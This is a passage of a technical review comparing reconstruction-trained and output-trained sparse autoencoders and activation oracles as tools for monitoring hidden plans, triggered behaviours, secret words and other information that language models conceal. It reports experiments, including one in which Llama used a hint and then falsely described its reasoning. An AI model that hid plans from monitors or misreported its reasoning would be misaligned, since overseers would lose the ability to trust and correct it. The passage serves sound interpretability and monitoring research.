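Features may compete only weakly for places among the active features in some dictionaries. Huang and colleagues compared SAEs trained on squared error with SAEs trained on KL divergence, and raised the number of active features from 16 to 50. The interpretability scores of the squared-error SAEs improved substantially, while those of the KL SAEs improved less. Huang and colleagues suggest that the KL objective requires fewer features and may be too easy to satisfy. If so, some places could go to other features with little increase in the loss, but the loss doesn't favor features that are useful for monitoring.

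Techniques for reviving dead features, which never enter the top $k$, complicate the prediction. In one run by Huang and colleagues on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the features died. They kept more than 90 percent of features active by adding an auxiliary loss that turns the encoder directions of dead features towards the current activation. This loss depends on what is in the activation, whether or not the output needs it, so it could bring a silent direction back into the dictionary. Tang and colleagues describe another common auxiliary loss, which trains dead features to reconstruct the original activation. An SAE that combines this loss with a KL loss is therefore partly trained on reconstruction.

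### A bit that matters only after a trigger

Most information a monitor wants probably affects the model's output on at least some inputs. A hidden plan, for example, may change the output only when a trigger appears. A simple calculation shows how rare the trigger can be before a dictionary trained on outputs drops the plan.

Suppose the plan is one bit. When the bit is on, the activation contains a component of length $r$ along some direction. The output depends on the bit only if a trigger occurs, which happens on a fraction $e$ of the tokens where the bit is on. On those tokens, losing the bit changes the output distribution by $D$ nats. Let $f$ be the weight of the L1 penalty in the output-trained dictionary.

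Dropping the bit then adds $eD$ to the average KL loss, and keeping it adds $fr$ to the penalty. Output training keeps the bit only if

$$eD > fr .$$

Suppose $D = 5$ and $fr = 0.001$. A loss of 5 nats is severe. It is roughly the loss when the decoded activation makes the model nearly certain of a token that had a probability of 1 in 150 under the original activation. Even so, the trigger must occur more often than once in 5,000 tokens.

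| How often the trigger occurs | Average KL loss from dropping the bit | Penalty for keeping it | Lower total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 tokens | 0.05 | 0.001 | keep |
| 1 in 5,000 tokens | 0.001 | 0.001 | tie |
| 1 in 1,000,000 tokens | 0.000005 | 0.001 | drop |
| never | 0 | 0.001 | drop |

At one occurrence in a million, training would keep the bit only if losing it changed the output by more than 1,000 nats. A weaker penalty lowers this threshold. As $f$ approaches zero, the objective favors keeping every effect on the output, however rare, but keeping a bit whose trigger never appears in the training data still does not improve the objective.

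For a reconstruction-trained dictionary with penalty weight $w$, the trigger frequency drops out. If the dictionary stores the bit with strength $s$, the loss on a token where the bit is on is

$$(r-s)^2 + ws ,$$

which is smallest at $s = r - w/2$. Training therefore keeps the bit if $r > w/2$, whether the trigger is common, rare or entirely absent. With $r = 1$ and $w = 0.1$, the stored strength is 0.95.

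Output training can also keep a bit that reconstruction drops. If $r$ is 0.04 and $w$ is still 0.1, squared-error training drops the bit however much it affects the output. Output training with $f = 0.001$ and $D = 5$ keeps it as long as the trigger occurs more often than once per 125,000 tokens. Reconstruction is therefore better for plans that are prominent in the activation but rarely acted on, and output training is better for faint signals that often affect the output.

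The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- The dictionary has a free place for the feature. If places are scarce, the bit has to save more loss than the feature it displaces. In the formula of Tang and colleagues, a feature of size 1 that occurs once in 10,000 tokens has the same weight as a feature of size 0.1 that occurs once in 100. A rare plan may therefore lose the competition in a reconstruction-trained dictionary too, although what counts there is how often the plan is present, not how often it is triggered.
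- The decoder direction has length one. Otherwise training could lengthen the direction and shrink the strength by the same factor, which would leave the decoded activation unchanged and make the L1 penalty almost disappear.
- The encoder can't read the trigger at the position where it reads the bit, for example because the trigger comes later in the text. If it could, it might learn a feature that is on only when both are present. The penalty and the benefit would then both scale with $e$, and training would keep the feature whenever $D > fr$, which is easily true here.

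The last case still wouldn't help a monitor that needs an early warning. The dictionary would contain a feature for the plan, but the feature would stay off until the trigger arrived. A researcher could find it by examining the dictionary, but a probe on the codes from ordinary inputs would miss it.

### The dispute over compression in deep networks

Researchers had earlier debated whether neural networks discard irrelevant information without a sparsity penalty. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes. The neurons used the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens at −1 and 1. They estimated mutual information by dividing each neuron's output range into 30 bins. They reported a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the label, and a long compression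 phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, and believed that compression largely explained why deep networks avoid overfitting.

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the compression with the original code, but it vanished when they switched to ReLU neurons, which are more common in practice. Their explanation is that hyperbolic tangent outputs crowd towards −1 and 1 as the weights grow, so most of them fall into the two outermost bins and the binned information drops, even though the exact outputs still differ. They also found compression when they trained without randomness, and found networks that generalized well without compressing.

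Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain more fully what the bins measure. Such a network loses no information about its input, but training moves the activations for inputs with the same label closer together, and this clustering lowers the binned estimate of information. When researchers add noise inside the network, the mutual information becomes meaningful, and it does fall as the clusters tighten.

Later experiments didn't settle the question. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an exact analysis of networks with coarsely rounded activations, lists six studies that observed a compression phase, six that did not and nine with mixed results. Work by Shwartz-Ziv appears on both sides of the list. Shwartz-Ziv and Alex Alemi found no compression phase in infinitely wide networks, yet the thesis that includes their study, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021), still defends the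 two-phase account.

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the problem of infinite information by using neurons that output only 0 or 1. They trained 375 networks and observed some compression in every group of experiments, usually a loss of at least a quarter of the peak information. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could increase the compression. More compressed networks did not consistently generalize better.

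Much of this dispute doesn't apply to feature dictionaries, because it is about whether networks trained with no penalty on their internal states compress anyway, and whether compression helps them generalize. An L1 penalty explicitly pushes a dictionary to drop silent features, so the ReLU networks that didn't compress are not evidence that a dictionary trained with that penalty would keep them. The compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported also wouldn't show that a TopK dictionary discards silent features.

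The experiment with 70 irrelevant inputs addresses the question more directly, because it measured the information that the task didn't need. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites another study, by Gabrié and colleagues, that found compression even with ReLU neurons when the task included irrelevant information. These results suggest that training on outputs can remove irrelevant information without a sparsity penalty, at least when that information would otherwise disturb the output. They don't show that training removes a belief that has its own direction and doesn't disturb the output.

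Nothnagel and Geiger show that once a layer has too many possible states, the standard estimate of its total information approaches the logarithm of the number of samples, whatever the layer contains. With 10,000 samples, they trust the estimate for at most ten binary neurons. For a sparse code with a capacity of 196 bits, the same estimate could never exceed 26 bits, even with 72 million tokens. Researchers therefore can't check a dictionary by measuring its total information and have to use probes to test for particular properties.

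If the language model itself discarded everything that doesn't help prediction, a dictionary would have little silent information to lose. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) estimated the information in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2 at successive stages of training. The model's representations first expanded and then slowly approached the bottleneck limit, while smaller models compressed poorly. But the estimate mostly counts information about individual tokens, so it could easily miss a belief about, say, whether the conversation is a test.

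The residual stream also hinders complete compression. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, points out that residual connections break the theory's assumption that each layer depends only on the one before it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that these connections tend to inhibit compression in transformers, and that even late layers contain very rich information.

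### What the training loss leaves undecided

Recent theory shows that neither objective fully determines what a dictionary contains. Reconstruction at least pushes the encoder to preserve the activation. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) describes the standard reasoning that an encoder could otherwise discard information arbitrarily. It proposes to get the same protection without a decoder by requiring every feature to vary and different features to be uncorrelated. These requirements stop the code from collapsing, but they don't ensure that the features include a particular belief.

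Reconstruction training can also get stuck at a poor solution, even when a perfect dictionary exists. Tang and colleagues construct a case with two true features and two dictionary entries, where one entry responds equally to both features and the other is dead. The code is then identical for the two features, so no probe could tell them apart. Training can stop there because the gradient is zero. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that SAEs fully recover the true features when these are extremely sparse. When features are less sparse, some can shrink or vanish from the dictionary.

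Even perfect reconstruction may not determine which features an encoder activates. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that uses the same dictionary and reconstructs the activations equally well but activates different features on some inputs. They also give conditions under which separate training runs should arrive at nearly the same dictionary and feature activations, including low reconstruction error and sufficiently distinct directions for features that are active on the same inputs.

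Output training doesn't aim for low reconstruction error, so that guarantee doesn't apply to it. It also allows more solutions with the same loss. Suppose a TopK dictionary trained only on KL divergence has a spare place in its code and an unused feature. If that feature had a silent decoder direction and switched on whenever the model held some belief, the output loss would stay exactly the same, but a probe could read the belief from the code. Two training runs could therefore reach equal losses but differ completely in which silent beliefs a monitor can read. If a researcher finds a silent belief in one such dictionary, only further runs with different random seeds can show whether the objective tends to preserve it or the first run kept it by chance.

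## What do end-to-end sparse autoencoders drop in experiments?

End-to-end SAEs drop directions that have little effect on the output, as expected from the gradient argument. In language models, the clearest example is a quirk of GPT-2's activations rather than a belief or a plan. The most direct test on a meaningful property that the output doesn't depend on used a model that analyzes neutrino detections, and the output-trained dictionaries lost that property.

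### Three dictionaries for GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model whose activations have 768 numbers. They gave each dictionary 46,080 features, 60 for each number in an activation, and trained it on about 410 million tokens of web text.

They compared the reconstruction and end-to-end losses given earlier with a third. A local SAE, in their terms, is one trained on reconstruction. The downstream SAE uses the end-to-end loss and adds the squared error at every later layer:

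$$L_{\text{downstream}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{N-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{N-1} \lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\ell$ is the dictionary's layer, $N$ is the number of layers, and $\hat a^{(k)}$ is the activation at layer $k$ when the model continues from the decoded activation. Braun and colleagues added this term because an end-to-end SAE might produce the right output while changing how the later layers compute it.

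The extra term also restores some of the penalty for dropping silent information. The residual stream carries a silent direction forward, so dropping the direction at layer 6 will usually cause an error at layer 7 as well. The downstream SAE is therefore trained partly for reconstruction.

For the main comparison, Braun and colleagues chose three dictionaries at layer 6 that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts.

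| Dictionary | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed 40 percent as many active features as the local one. With equal numbers of active features, both output-trained kinds raised the prediction loss by less than 45 percent as much as the local kind. Neither doubling the local SAE's training data nor enlarging its dictionary noticeably closed the gap. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

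These numbers are the main argument for the method. A researcher who wants to know why a model produced some output has fewer features to read, and fewer of them describe structure that the model ignores. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with clusters of similar features. In one cluster, the local SAE had separate features for phrases such as "led by", "directed by" and "killed by", while the downstream SAE's features responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. Another cluster, mostly for tokens late in a long text, contained 91 local features and 18 downstream ones, although the downstream SAE may have kept other positional features elsewhere. But in a cluster mostly for the token that separates documents, the downstream SAE had more features than the local SAE, 48 compared with 2.

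The features in the smaller dictionaries were no harder to interpret. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, and a second model used the explanation to predict when the feature would be active. Among dictionaries with similar prediction loss, downstream features scored higher on this test than local ones at layers 2 and 6, with no clear difference at layer 10.

None of this shows that the output-trained codes contain less information. A dictionary with one broad feature for "by" could still distinguish "directed by" from "killed by" through other features active on the same token. To find out what is missing, one has to check the codes for a specific piece of information.

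### Why the features change with the random seed

Braun and colleagues trained each kind of SAE twice with different random seeds. The two local SAEs learned similar feature directions, as did the two downstream SAEs, but the two end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones.

The reason is that a local SAE has a single target for each activation, while an end-to-end SAE has many. For the earlier activation $3u + 2v$, where the later layers don't respond to $v$, the decoded vectors $3u$, $3u + v$ and $3u - 5v$ are equally good for the end-to-end SAE. With hundreds of dimensions and many directions like $v$, training can settle on many different dictionaries. The vectors may also differ in ways that the later layers do respond to, as long as the effects cancel before the output. The end-to-end SAE had much higher reconstruction error than the local SAE at every later layer, despite similar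 prediction loss. The downstream term removes much of this freedom by fixing the targets at the later layers.

End-to-end training doesn't fully constrain even the length of an activation. GPT-2 rescales activations to a standard size before each attention or MLP block, so a shortened vector can have nearly the same effect, and the sparsity penalty favors shorter vectors. At layer 10, excluding the first token of each text, the vectors decoded by the end-to-end SAE averaged 15 percent of their original length, compared with 91 percent for the local SAE. But shrinking every vector by the same factor loses no information. Correcting for length improved the end-to-end reconstructions, though they were still not as good as the local ones.

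Ordinary SAEs also vary between training runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which two training runs of the same SAE shared only about 30 percent of their features. Braun and colleagues therefore found a difference of degree, and their evidence comes from a few dictionaries for one small model.

### A direction that one dictionary stopped reproducing

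An appendix to the same paper contains the most direct demonstration of the mechanism. Braun and colleagues mapped the features of a local and a downstream SAE at layer 10 and found a region with 593 local features and only 2 downstream ones. The features had no obvious common meaning, but they all pointed partly away from the first principal direction of the activations, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. At layer 10, this is almost exactly the direction of the enormous activations that GPT-2 produces at the first token of every text, position 0. Tokens that mark the end of a document have smaller outliers in the same direction.

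The experiments measured how well a dictionary preserves a direction by correlating each activation's component along that direction with the same component of the decoded activation. For the downstream SAE, the correlation was 0.996 at position 0 and 0.262 everywhere else. At those other positions, the decoded component accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in the original (0.262 squared). Shrinkage can't explain the low correlation, because multiplying every value by the same factor leaves a correlation unchanged. The local SAE preserved the direction faithfully.

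The next step was to check whether the model uses what the downstream SAE lost. For every position after the first, they removed the component along this direction and put in the component from a different text:

$$a(x)_i \leftarrow a(x)_i - P\,a(x)_i + P\,a(x')_j .$$

$P$ projects an activation onto the chosen direction, $x$ is the original text, and $x'$ and $j$ are another text and another position after the first. If the activation is $3u + 2v$ and the other text's activation has a component of $-1$ along the chosen direction $v$, the result is $3u - v$. Only the chosen component changes. Researchers call this a resample ablation. It has an advantage over setting the component to zero, because zero might be a value that the model never encounters, which could disturb the output for that reason alone.

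The swap changed the output distribution by only 0.01 nats of KL divergence. The same swap along any of the other top 30 principal directions had a larger effect. So although the activations vary most along this direction, their exact value along it hardly affects the output after position 0.

The downstream term should have helped preserve the direction somewhat, since it also trained the SAE to match a later activation. However, its weight at layer 10 was only 0.05, compared with 2.5 at layers 2 and 6. That may be why the SAE reproduced the huge values at position 0, where errors would add a lot to the loss even at that weight, but not the smaller variation elsewhere. The local SAE also used more active features per token, 163 compared with 70 for the downstream SAE, in the pair of layer 10 dictionaries that Braun and colleagues matched for prediction loss.

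The result has two larger gaps as evidence about monitoring. First, the direction reflects outlier activations, and nobody has found a belief or any other readable content in its variation at ordinary positions. The experiment therefore confirms that output training can discard a prominent direction that has little effect on the output, but it isn't an example of lost knowledge. Second, the correlation compares the original activation with the decoded one, whereas a monitor might read the code. Several features together could still predict the component even though the decoder doesn't reconstruct it, and only a probe trained on the code would show whether they do.

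The 0.01-nat figure is an average, so it doesn't rule out a rare but large effect. A change of 5 nats on one token in 500 would give the same average. But many states of interest to a monitor could have even smaller effects. Dropping the nearly silent belief in the earlier example would cause a change of about 0.00005 nats, 200 times smaller than the change from this swap.

A later result provides much weaker evidence of the same effect. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to select, for each token, the layer whose activation most influenced the next-token prediction, and trained one SAE on the selected activations with squared error. It then compared the reconstruction error with the prediction gradient, the direction in which a small change would most improve the prediction. The two were even closer to perpendicular than a random vector would be, with an average absolute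 cosine of 0.010 against 0.018. But almost any vector in a space of about 2,000 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a given direction, and a gradient describes only small changes. When Zeng and colleagues added the perpendicular part of the error back, the prediction loss rose by 0.33, so the SAE had left out something that affects the output considerably.

### A short fine-tune and a drop in benchmark scores

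Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, asked whether an SAE needs output training from the start. The proposed recipe trains on squared error for most of the run and uses a combined loss only for the last 25 million tokens:

$$L = \tfrac12\left(\lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

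Karvonen recomputes $\alpha$ for each batch so that both terms are equal in size. This short stage closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap in prediction loss between the original model and the model with the SAE inserted. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, it took about half the time of full output training. It matched or beat full output training at three of four sparsity levels and did worse at the fourth, which allowed only 20 active features per token.

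Two further results suggest that reconstruction-trained dictionaries already contain most of what the output depends on. A rank-2 adapter, which makes only a very small change to the SAE's weights, achieved more than half of the improvement. Other small corrections placed after the SAE also helped, but they added little once the SAE had been fine-tuned, so Karvonen suspected that both methods correct the same source of error and that it is easy to fix.

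Karvonen fine-tuned one SAE on KL alone and another on KL plus squared error. Their prediction losses were virtually the same, but the KL-only SAE had a much larger squared error. Many decoded activations are therefore equally good for the output, and a squared-error term can select one close to the original with almost no increase in prediction loss. That is a practical reason to include the term for anyone who wants both faithful outputs and a chance of keeping silent features.

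Full output training did less well on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. Despite similar prediction loss, the fully end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower on several of them, including these four:

- Targeted probe perturbation starts with one probe for each class in a group, such as professions. The tester switches off the features that matter most to one probe and checks whether that probe gets worse while the others are unaffected.
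- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is male. The tester switches off the features most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- RAVEL tests whether changing a few features can alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without altering a related fact, such as the language people speak there.
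- Feature absorption measures how often a general feature stays off because a more specific feature has taken over the case.

All four tests measure how neatly a dictionary separates concepts into individual features, not whether the information is present. A concept spread evenly over 50 features would score badly, yet a probe that uses all the features might detect it perfectly. The tests also use concepts such as professions and the locations of cities, which a language model often needs to predict the next token. Lower scores therefore aren't evidence that silent information has disappeared.

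Two of the tests don't reliably measure what they're meant to. Chanin checked several SAEBench measures on artificial data with known features and on SAEs at successive stages of training. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation often gave an SAE a lower score the longer it trained. Chanin recommends avoiding both. RAVEL's main measure was more reliable and barely varied when Chanin repeated it. Chanin didn't check absorption, so the RAVEL result is the best supported of the four lower scores.

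Karvonen offers two explanations for the drop. The first is that it could be an artifact of training. Reconstruction training can shuffle activations from many texts together, but output training has to process whole passages, so each batch contains closely related tokens. Karvonen's results count against this explanation. The squared-error SAEs in the comparison saw the same passages in the same order, without shuffling, and still scored higher. Fine-tuning with 32 passages per batch instead of 2 also made no significant difference, although Karvonen didn't repeat that check for full output training.

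The other explanation is that end-to-end features are closer to the model's computation, which may be more tangled than the concepts in the tests. The shorter codes that Braun and colleagues found fit this explanation, but Karvonen presents it only as a possibility and doesn't test it. It also assumes that the end-to-end SAE produces the output through the same computation as the model. This is more plausible for Karvonen's SAE, which was trained with a squared-error term throughout, than for one trained on KL alone.

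The short fine-tune had no consistent effect on the benchmark. It raised RAVEL scores and lowered spurious correlation removal scores for SAEs with an L1-style penalty, but did the opposite for TopK SAEs.

### Better outputs from the same code

Prediction loss can also improve without any change in what a monitor reads. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps a trained SAE fixed and adjusts the language model around it. The method adds a small correction to the model's weight matrices and trains it to minimize the KL divergence between the original model's output and the output with the SAE inserted. With SAEs for Google's Gemma models, it closed 30 to 55 percent of the loss gap. It matched the prediction loss of an end-to-end SAE 2 to 20 times faster, though on Llama-3.2-1B the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss.

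In the main Gemma experiments, the corrections applied only to layers after the SAE. Neither the SAE's input activation nor its encoder changed, so every token had the same code before and after. A probe on that code would perform identically even though the output error had fallen by as much as half. Zeng and colleagues produced a similar case when they froze an encoder and fine-tuned only the decoder, which reduced the KL divergence by about four fifths. A developer therefore can't use prediction loss to determine whether one code is better than another for monitoring.

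With the same SAE, the adapted model's activations in the later layers also stayed slightly closer to the original ones than the unadapted model's did. Training to match the output therefore doesn't have to make the model compute it differently, at least when the SAE has first learned to reconstruct activations.

### A silent property in a neutrino model

The experiment closest to this question is in physics. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) studies PolarBERT, a transformer that reads light pulses from the IceCube detector in Antarctica and estimates the direction a neutrino came from. The last layer summarizes each event in 256 numbers, and a small output network, the direction head, computes the direction from those numbers alone.

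They first trained an ordinary reconstruction-trained dictionary with 1,024 features, about 16 of them active per event. It reproduced the summary almost perfectly. Replacing the summary with its decoded version moved the predicted direction by 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees when the average summary was used instead. One feature identified "bright-clean" events, which have a lot of light and few pulses of the kind most prone to detector noise. Removing or overwriting this feature, or others that described recognizable physical properties, left the predicted direction essentially unchanged, even though the summary contained this information.

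Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained dictionaries to preserve the direction head's output. They scored features by AUROC, the probability that a feature is stronger on a random event of the target kind than on a random contrasting event, where 0.5 is chance. In dictionaries trained only on the output, the best feature for bright-clean events scored 0.53. When they added a reconstruction term, a good feature reappeared, scoring about 0.87 to 0.88, but it was not among the features that affected the output. The gradient argument predicts this result for a property that is prominent in the activation but unused by the output.

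The lost property was also useful for a kind of monitoring. They trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict the error in the direction estimate. For the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error, the median error was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when they selected events by the best single detector measurement. Interventions showed that the second head relied on the bright-clean feature and related ones, which made almost no difference to the direction estimate itself.

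The loss may be smaller in a language model. A direction in the sky takes only two numbers to specify, while a language model's output distribution is much richer, so a belief is more likely to leave some trace in it. The AUROC scores also describe single features, so a probe that combines many features might recover some of what the best one misses.

No one appears to have published the equivalent test on an end-to-end SAE for a language model. The test would need a property that is known to be present in the activations but doesn't affect the model's output on the test prompts, such as the user's gender when the model trained to conceal it is doing arithmetic. Researchers could train the same probe on the raw activations, on reconstruction-trained codes and on end-to-end codes from several random seeds, and compare the accuracies.

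## Does predicting behavior further ahead keep more?

In principle, a dictionary must keep more information to predict text further ahead, because a belief that doesn't affect the next token may still affect the tenth. The gain was more limited in the main experiment on this idea, where the dictionary improved with training and then leveled off. Much of the information it missed does affect behavior. Several later methods skip the dictionary and train a language model to answer questions about raw activations. That model receives all the information in the activations but can learn to ignore it.

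### How a Predictive Concept Decoder works

Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce describe a system called a Predictive Concept Decoder, which consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is the 16-feature one used earlier to estimate the capacity of a sparse code. It applies one linear layer to the activations at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps the 16 strongest features. The decoder is a second copy of Llama with a small trainable correction to its weights. It receives only those 16 features per token, converted back into a vector, and not the original activation.

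Training has two stages. In the first, Huang and colleagues cut web passages into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. Llama processes the first two pieces, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third, one token at a time. Encoder and decoder learn together by minimizing

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, Z),$$

where $s_t$ is a token of the third piece and $Z$ is the code for the whole second piece. In the second stage, they freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as the user's job or marital status.

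The encoder stays fixed in the second stage, so training on the questions can improve how the decoder uses the code but can't add information to the code. Only the web text determines what the encoder keeps, and Llama didn't write that text. If Llama had a hidden plan to insert vulnerabilities into software, knowing the plan wouldn't help predict how a web page continues. Such a plan could influence Llama's own predictions for the third piece. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match those predictions, but feature quality leveled off even earlier.

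### Why a longer target calls for a finer code

Let $Q_n(A)$ be the model's distribution over all possible sequences of the next $n$ tokens. By the same argument as for a single token, it is the minimal sufficient code for those $n$ tokens. Adding up the probabilities of all sequences that begin with the same token gives $Q_1(A)$. The code for the longer target therefore determines the code for the shorter one, and it contains at least as much information about any property $S$. It follows that

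$$I(A;S \mid Q_n(A)) \le I(A;S \mid Q_1(A)),$$

so lengthening the target can reduce the loss or leave it unchanged, but never increase it.

Suppose a model represents whether the user is a child or an adult, and the two are equally likely. Its reply begins with the same four tokens either way, and the fifth is "simple" with probability 0.9 for a child and 0.1 for an adult. A minimal code for the next four tokens discards this one bit of information, which is kept in full if the code covers the next five.

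Weak effects also add up over multiple tokens. In the earlier example of a belief that barely affects the output, the break-even bottleneck weight for keeping the belief exactly was about 13,900. If the belief independently shifted each of the next 16 tokens by the same small amount, it would provide about 16 times as much information about the output, and the break-even weight would fall to about 870.

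A belief that changes none of the 16 tokens still adds nothing to the training signal. Training an encoder on questions would also require the code to keep every distinction that changes any of the answers. But someone has to supply the correct answers, and answers taken from the model's behavior can't cover a belief that never affects that behavior.

### Where the gains stopped

Huang and colleagues scored how well a written description of a feature predicts when it is active. They also measured how well the features cover user attributes by finding the single feature that best separates, for example, married from divorced users. Both scores rose with more training data and then leveled off somewhere between 72 and 144 million tokens.

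To find the cause, they trained SAEs on KL divergence, as in end-to-end training. One version measured the divergence on the 16 tokens whose activations the SAE replaced, and another on the 16 tokens after them. Both leveled off like the Predictive Concept Decoder, and their coverage of user attributes declined with more data. An ordinary squared-error SAE with 50 active features eventually overtook the Predictive Concept Decoder.

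Moving the target 16 tokens later therefore did not prevent the plateau. However, the comparison understates the value of looking ahead. Later positions attend to earlier ones, so even the first version trained some activations on their effects up to 15 tokens later.

The dataset keeps only conversations in which Llama's answers to several questions are consistent with the assumed attribute, so these attributes do affect its behavior. The decline in coverage therefore isn't evidence that training removed silent information. Coverage may have declined because the KL objective is too easy to satisfy, which is the explanation Huang and colleagues suggest for the plateau. Or an assumption about a user may affect answers in a chat but rarely affect the next few tokens of a web page, which would make it nearly silent over the training text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.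 It also tested one feature at a time, so it could have missed an attribute spread over several features.

A second comparison favored training on prediction. After fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues asked the decoder about the user's gender and age, which they had left out of the fine-tuning questions. With at least 36 million tokens of pretraining, the decoder did about as well as LatentQA, a similar system whose decoder receives the whole activation. When they replaced the encoder with a frozen squared-error SAE and trained only the decoder, accuracy was poor. Joint training evidently produces a code that the decoder can use more easily. To show that the SAE's code contained less information about gender or age, they would also have needed to train probes on both codes.

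### Jailbreaks, secret hints and injected concepts

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the decoder could report things that Llama would not. In one test, they used three types of jailbreak (prompts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request) and asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about. The decoder received features from the prompt but not the response. For one type, it identified the harmful activity about half the time, while LatentQA and asking Llama directly each worked less than 30 percent of the time. For another type, removing the bottleneck and giving the decoder the raw activations more than tripled its success rate.

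That increase is clear evidence that the 16-feature code had lost usable information. Some of the loss came from the limit of 16 features, since allowing 32 from the same dictionary also improved detection. But Llama went on to comply with these requests, so the missing information was about behavior, not silent.

In the secret-hint test, Llama had to name a large prime, such as the 9,950th. The prompt gave the answer as a hint and told Llama to pretend it had worked the answer out. When asked afterwards how it got the answer, Llama usually made up a clever calculation. The decoder often reported that Llama had used the hint. It did so most reliably without the bottleneck, and LatentQA was a close second. With 16 features, the decoder had some success only after 72 million tokens of pretraining.

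Llama used the hint and denied it, so this is a case of latent knowledge. But anyone who read the prompt would have found the hint too. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) reconstructed input text from activations and gave a language model only the reconstruction. On most of their tasks, that model answered about as well as LatentQA. The decoder may likewise have recovered the prompt's words without detecting anything about how Llama used them. All the scored prompts contained a hint, so the results also don't show how often the decoder reports a shortcut when there is none.

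Injected concepts come closer to silent information, because the input text doesn't mention them. For each of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, Huang and colleagues took the activations for a passage about the concept, subtracted those for an unrelated passage, and added the resulting direction to Llama's activations on the message "Hi." The decoder named the concept more often than LatentQA or Llama itself did. But when they compared the directions themselves with each dictionary's features, the ordinary SAE had more features that matched the concept. They conclude that ordinary SAEs may still be the best dictionaries for studying a model's activations.

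That comparison only modestly supports the prediction that reconstruction keeps more of what is in the activation. Huang and colleagues built the directions themselves, and Llama may never represent its own concepts this way. They also didn't choose directions that leave the output unchanged, which a real test of silence would have to do.

### Readers that receive the whole activation

LatentQA avoids the bottleneck by training a language model to answer questions about activations directly. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which a commercial language model writes prompts that give the target model a goal or persona, along with questions and answers about that goal or persona. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added yes-or-no classification tasks and the prediction of up to 20 tokens before or after the activations in *Activation Oracles*. They call a model trained on this mixture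 an activation oracle.

Oracles were tested on information missing from the prompt. One set of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time from activations on prompts that had failed to extract it, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models had learned invented biographies. When the prompt contained only a person's name, oracles for open models gave the right detail, such as a favorite food, about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained reader. Oracles can therefore recover some information that the current text doesn't reveal. But these models use the secret words and biographies in other contexts, so the results don't show whether oracles can recover information that never affects behavior.

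An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues gave the target model facts about invented people with invented attributes, the LatentQA oracle recovered none of the facts. After they taught the facts to the oracle instead, it reported them even when reading activations from a model that had never learned them.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried to rule out answers based on nearby text. They gave a model either a complete problem or one with key information missing, and made it process the same short phrase in both cases. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. Without a probe for the same state, this doesn't show whether the oracle failed to use the difference or the activations at those tokens didn't contain it. The conference version, *Current Activation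 Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends also running an oracle without any activations to see how much it can guess.

In one encouraging result from the same experiments, Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model's activations very slightly towards the concept of a pirate, and the oracle detected the change before another language model could find any sign of it in the text. The signal was artificial, though, as it was with Transluce's injected concepts.

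*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the oracles' apparent failures came from how they reported their answers. On a test for sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answer to please the user, an oracle was right only half the time because it usually answered "No". But the relative scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" still separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

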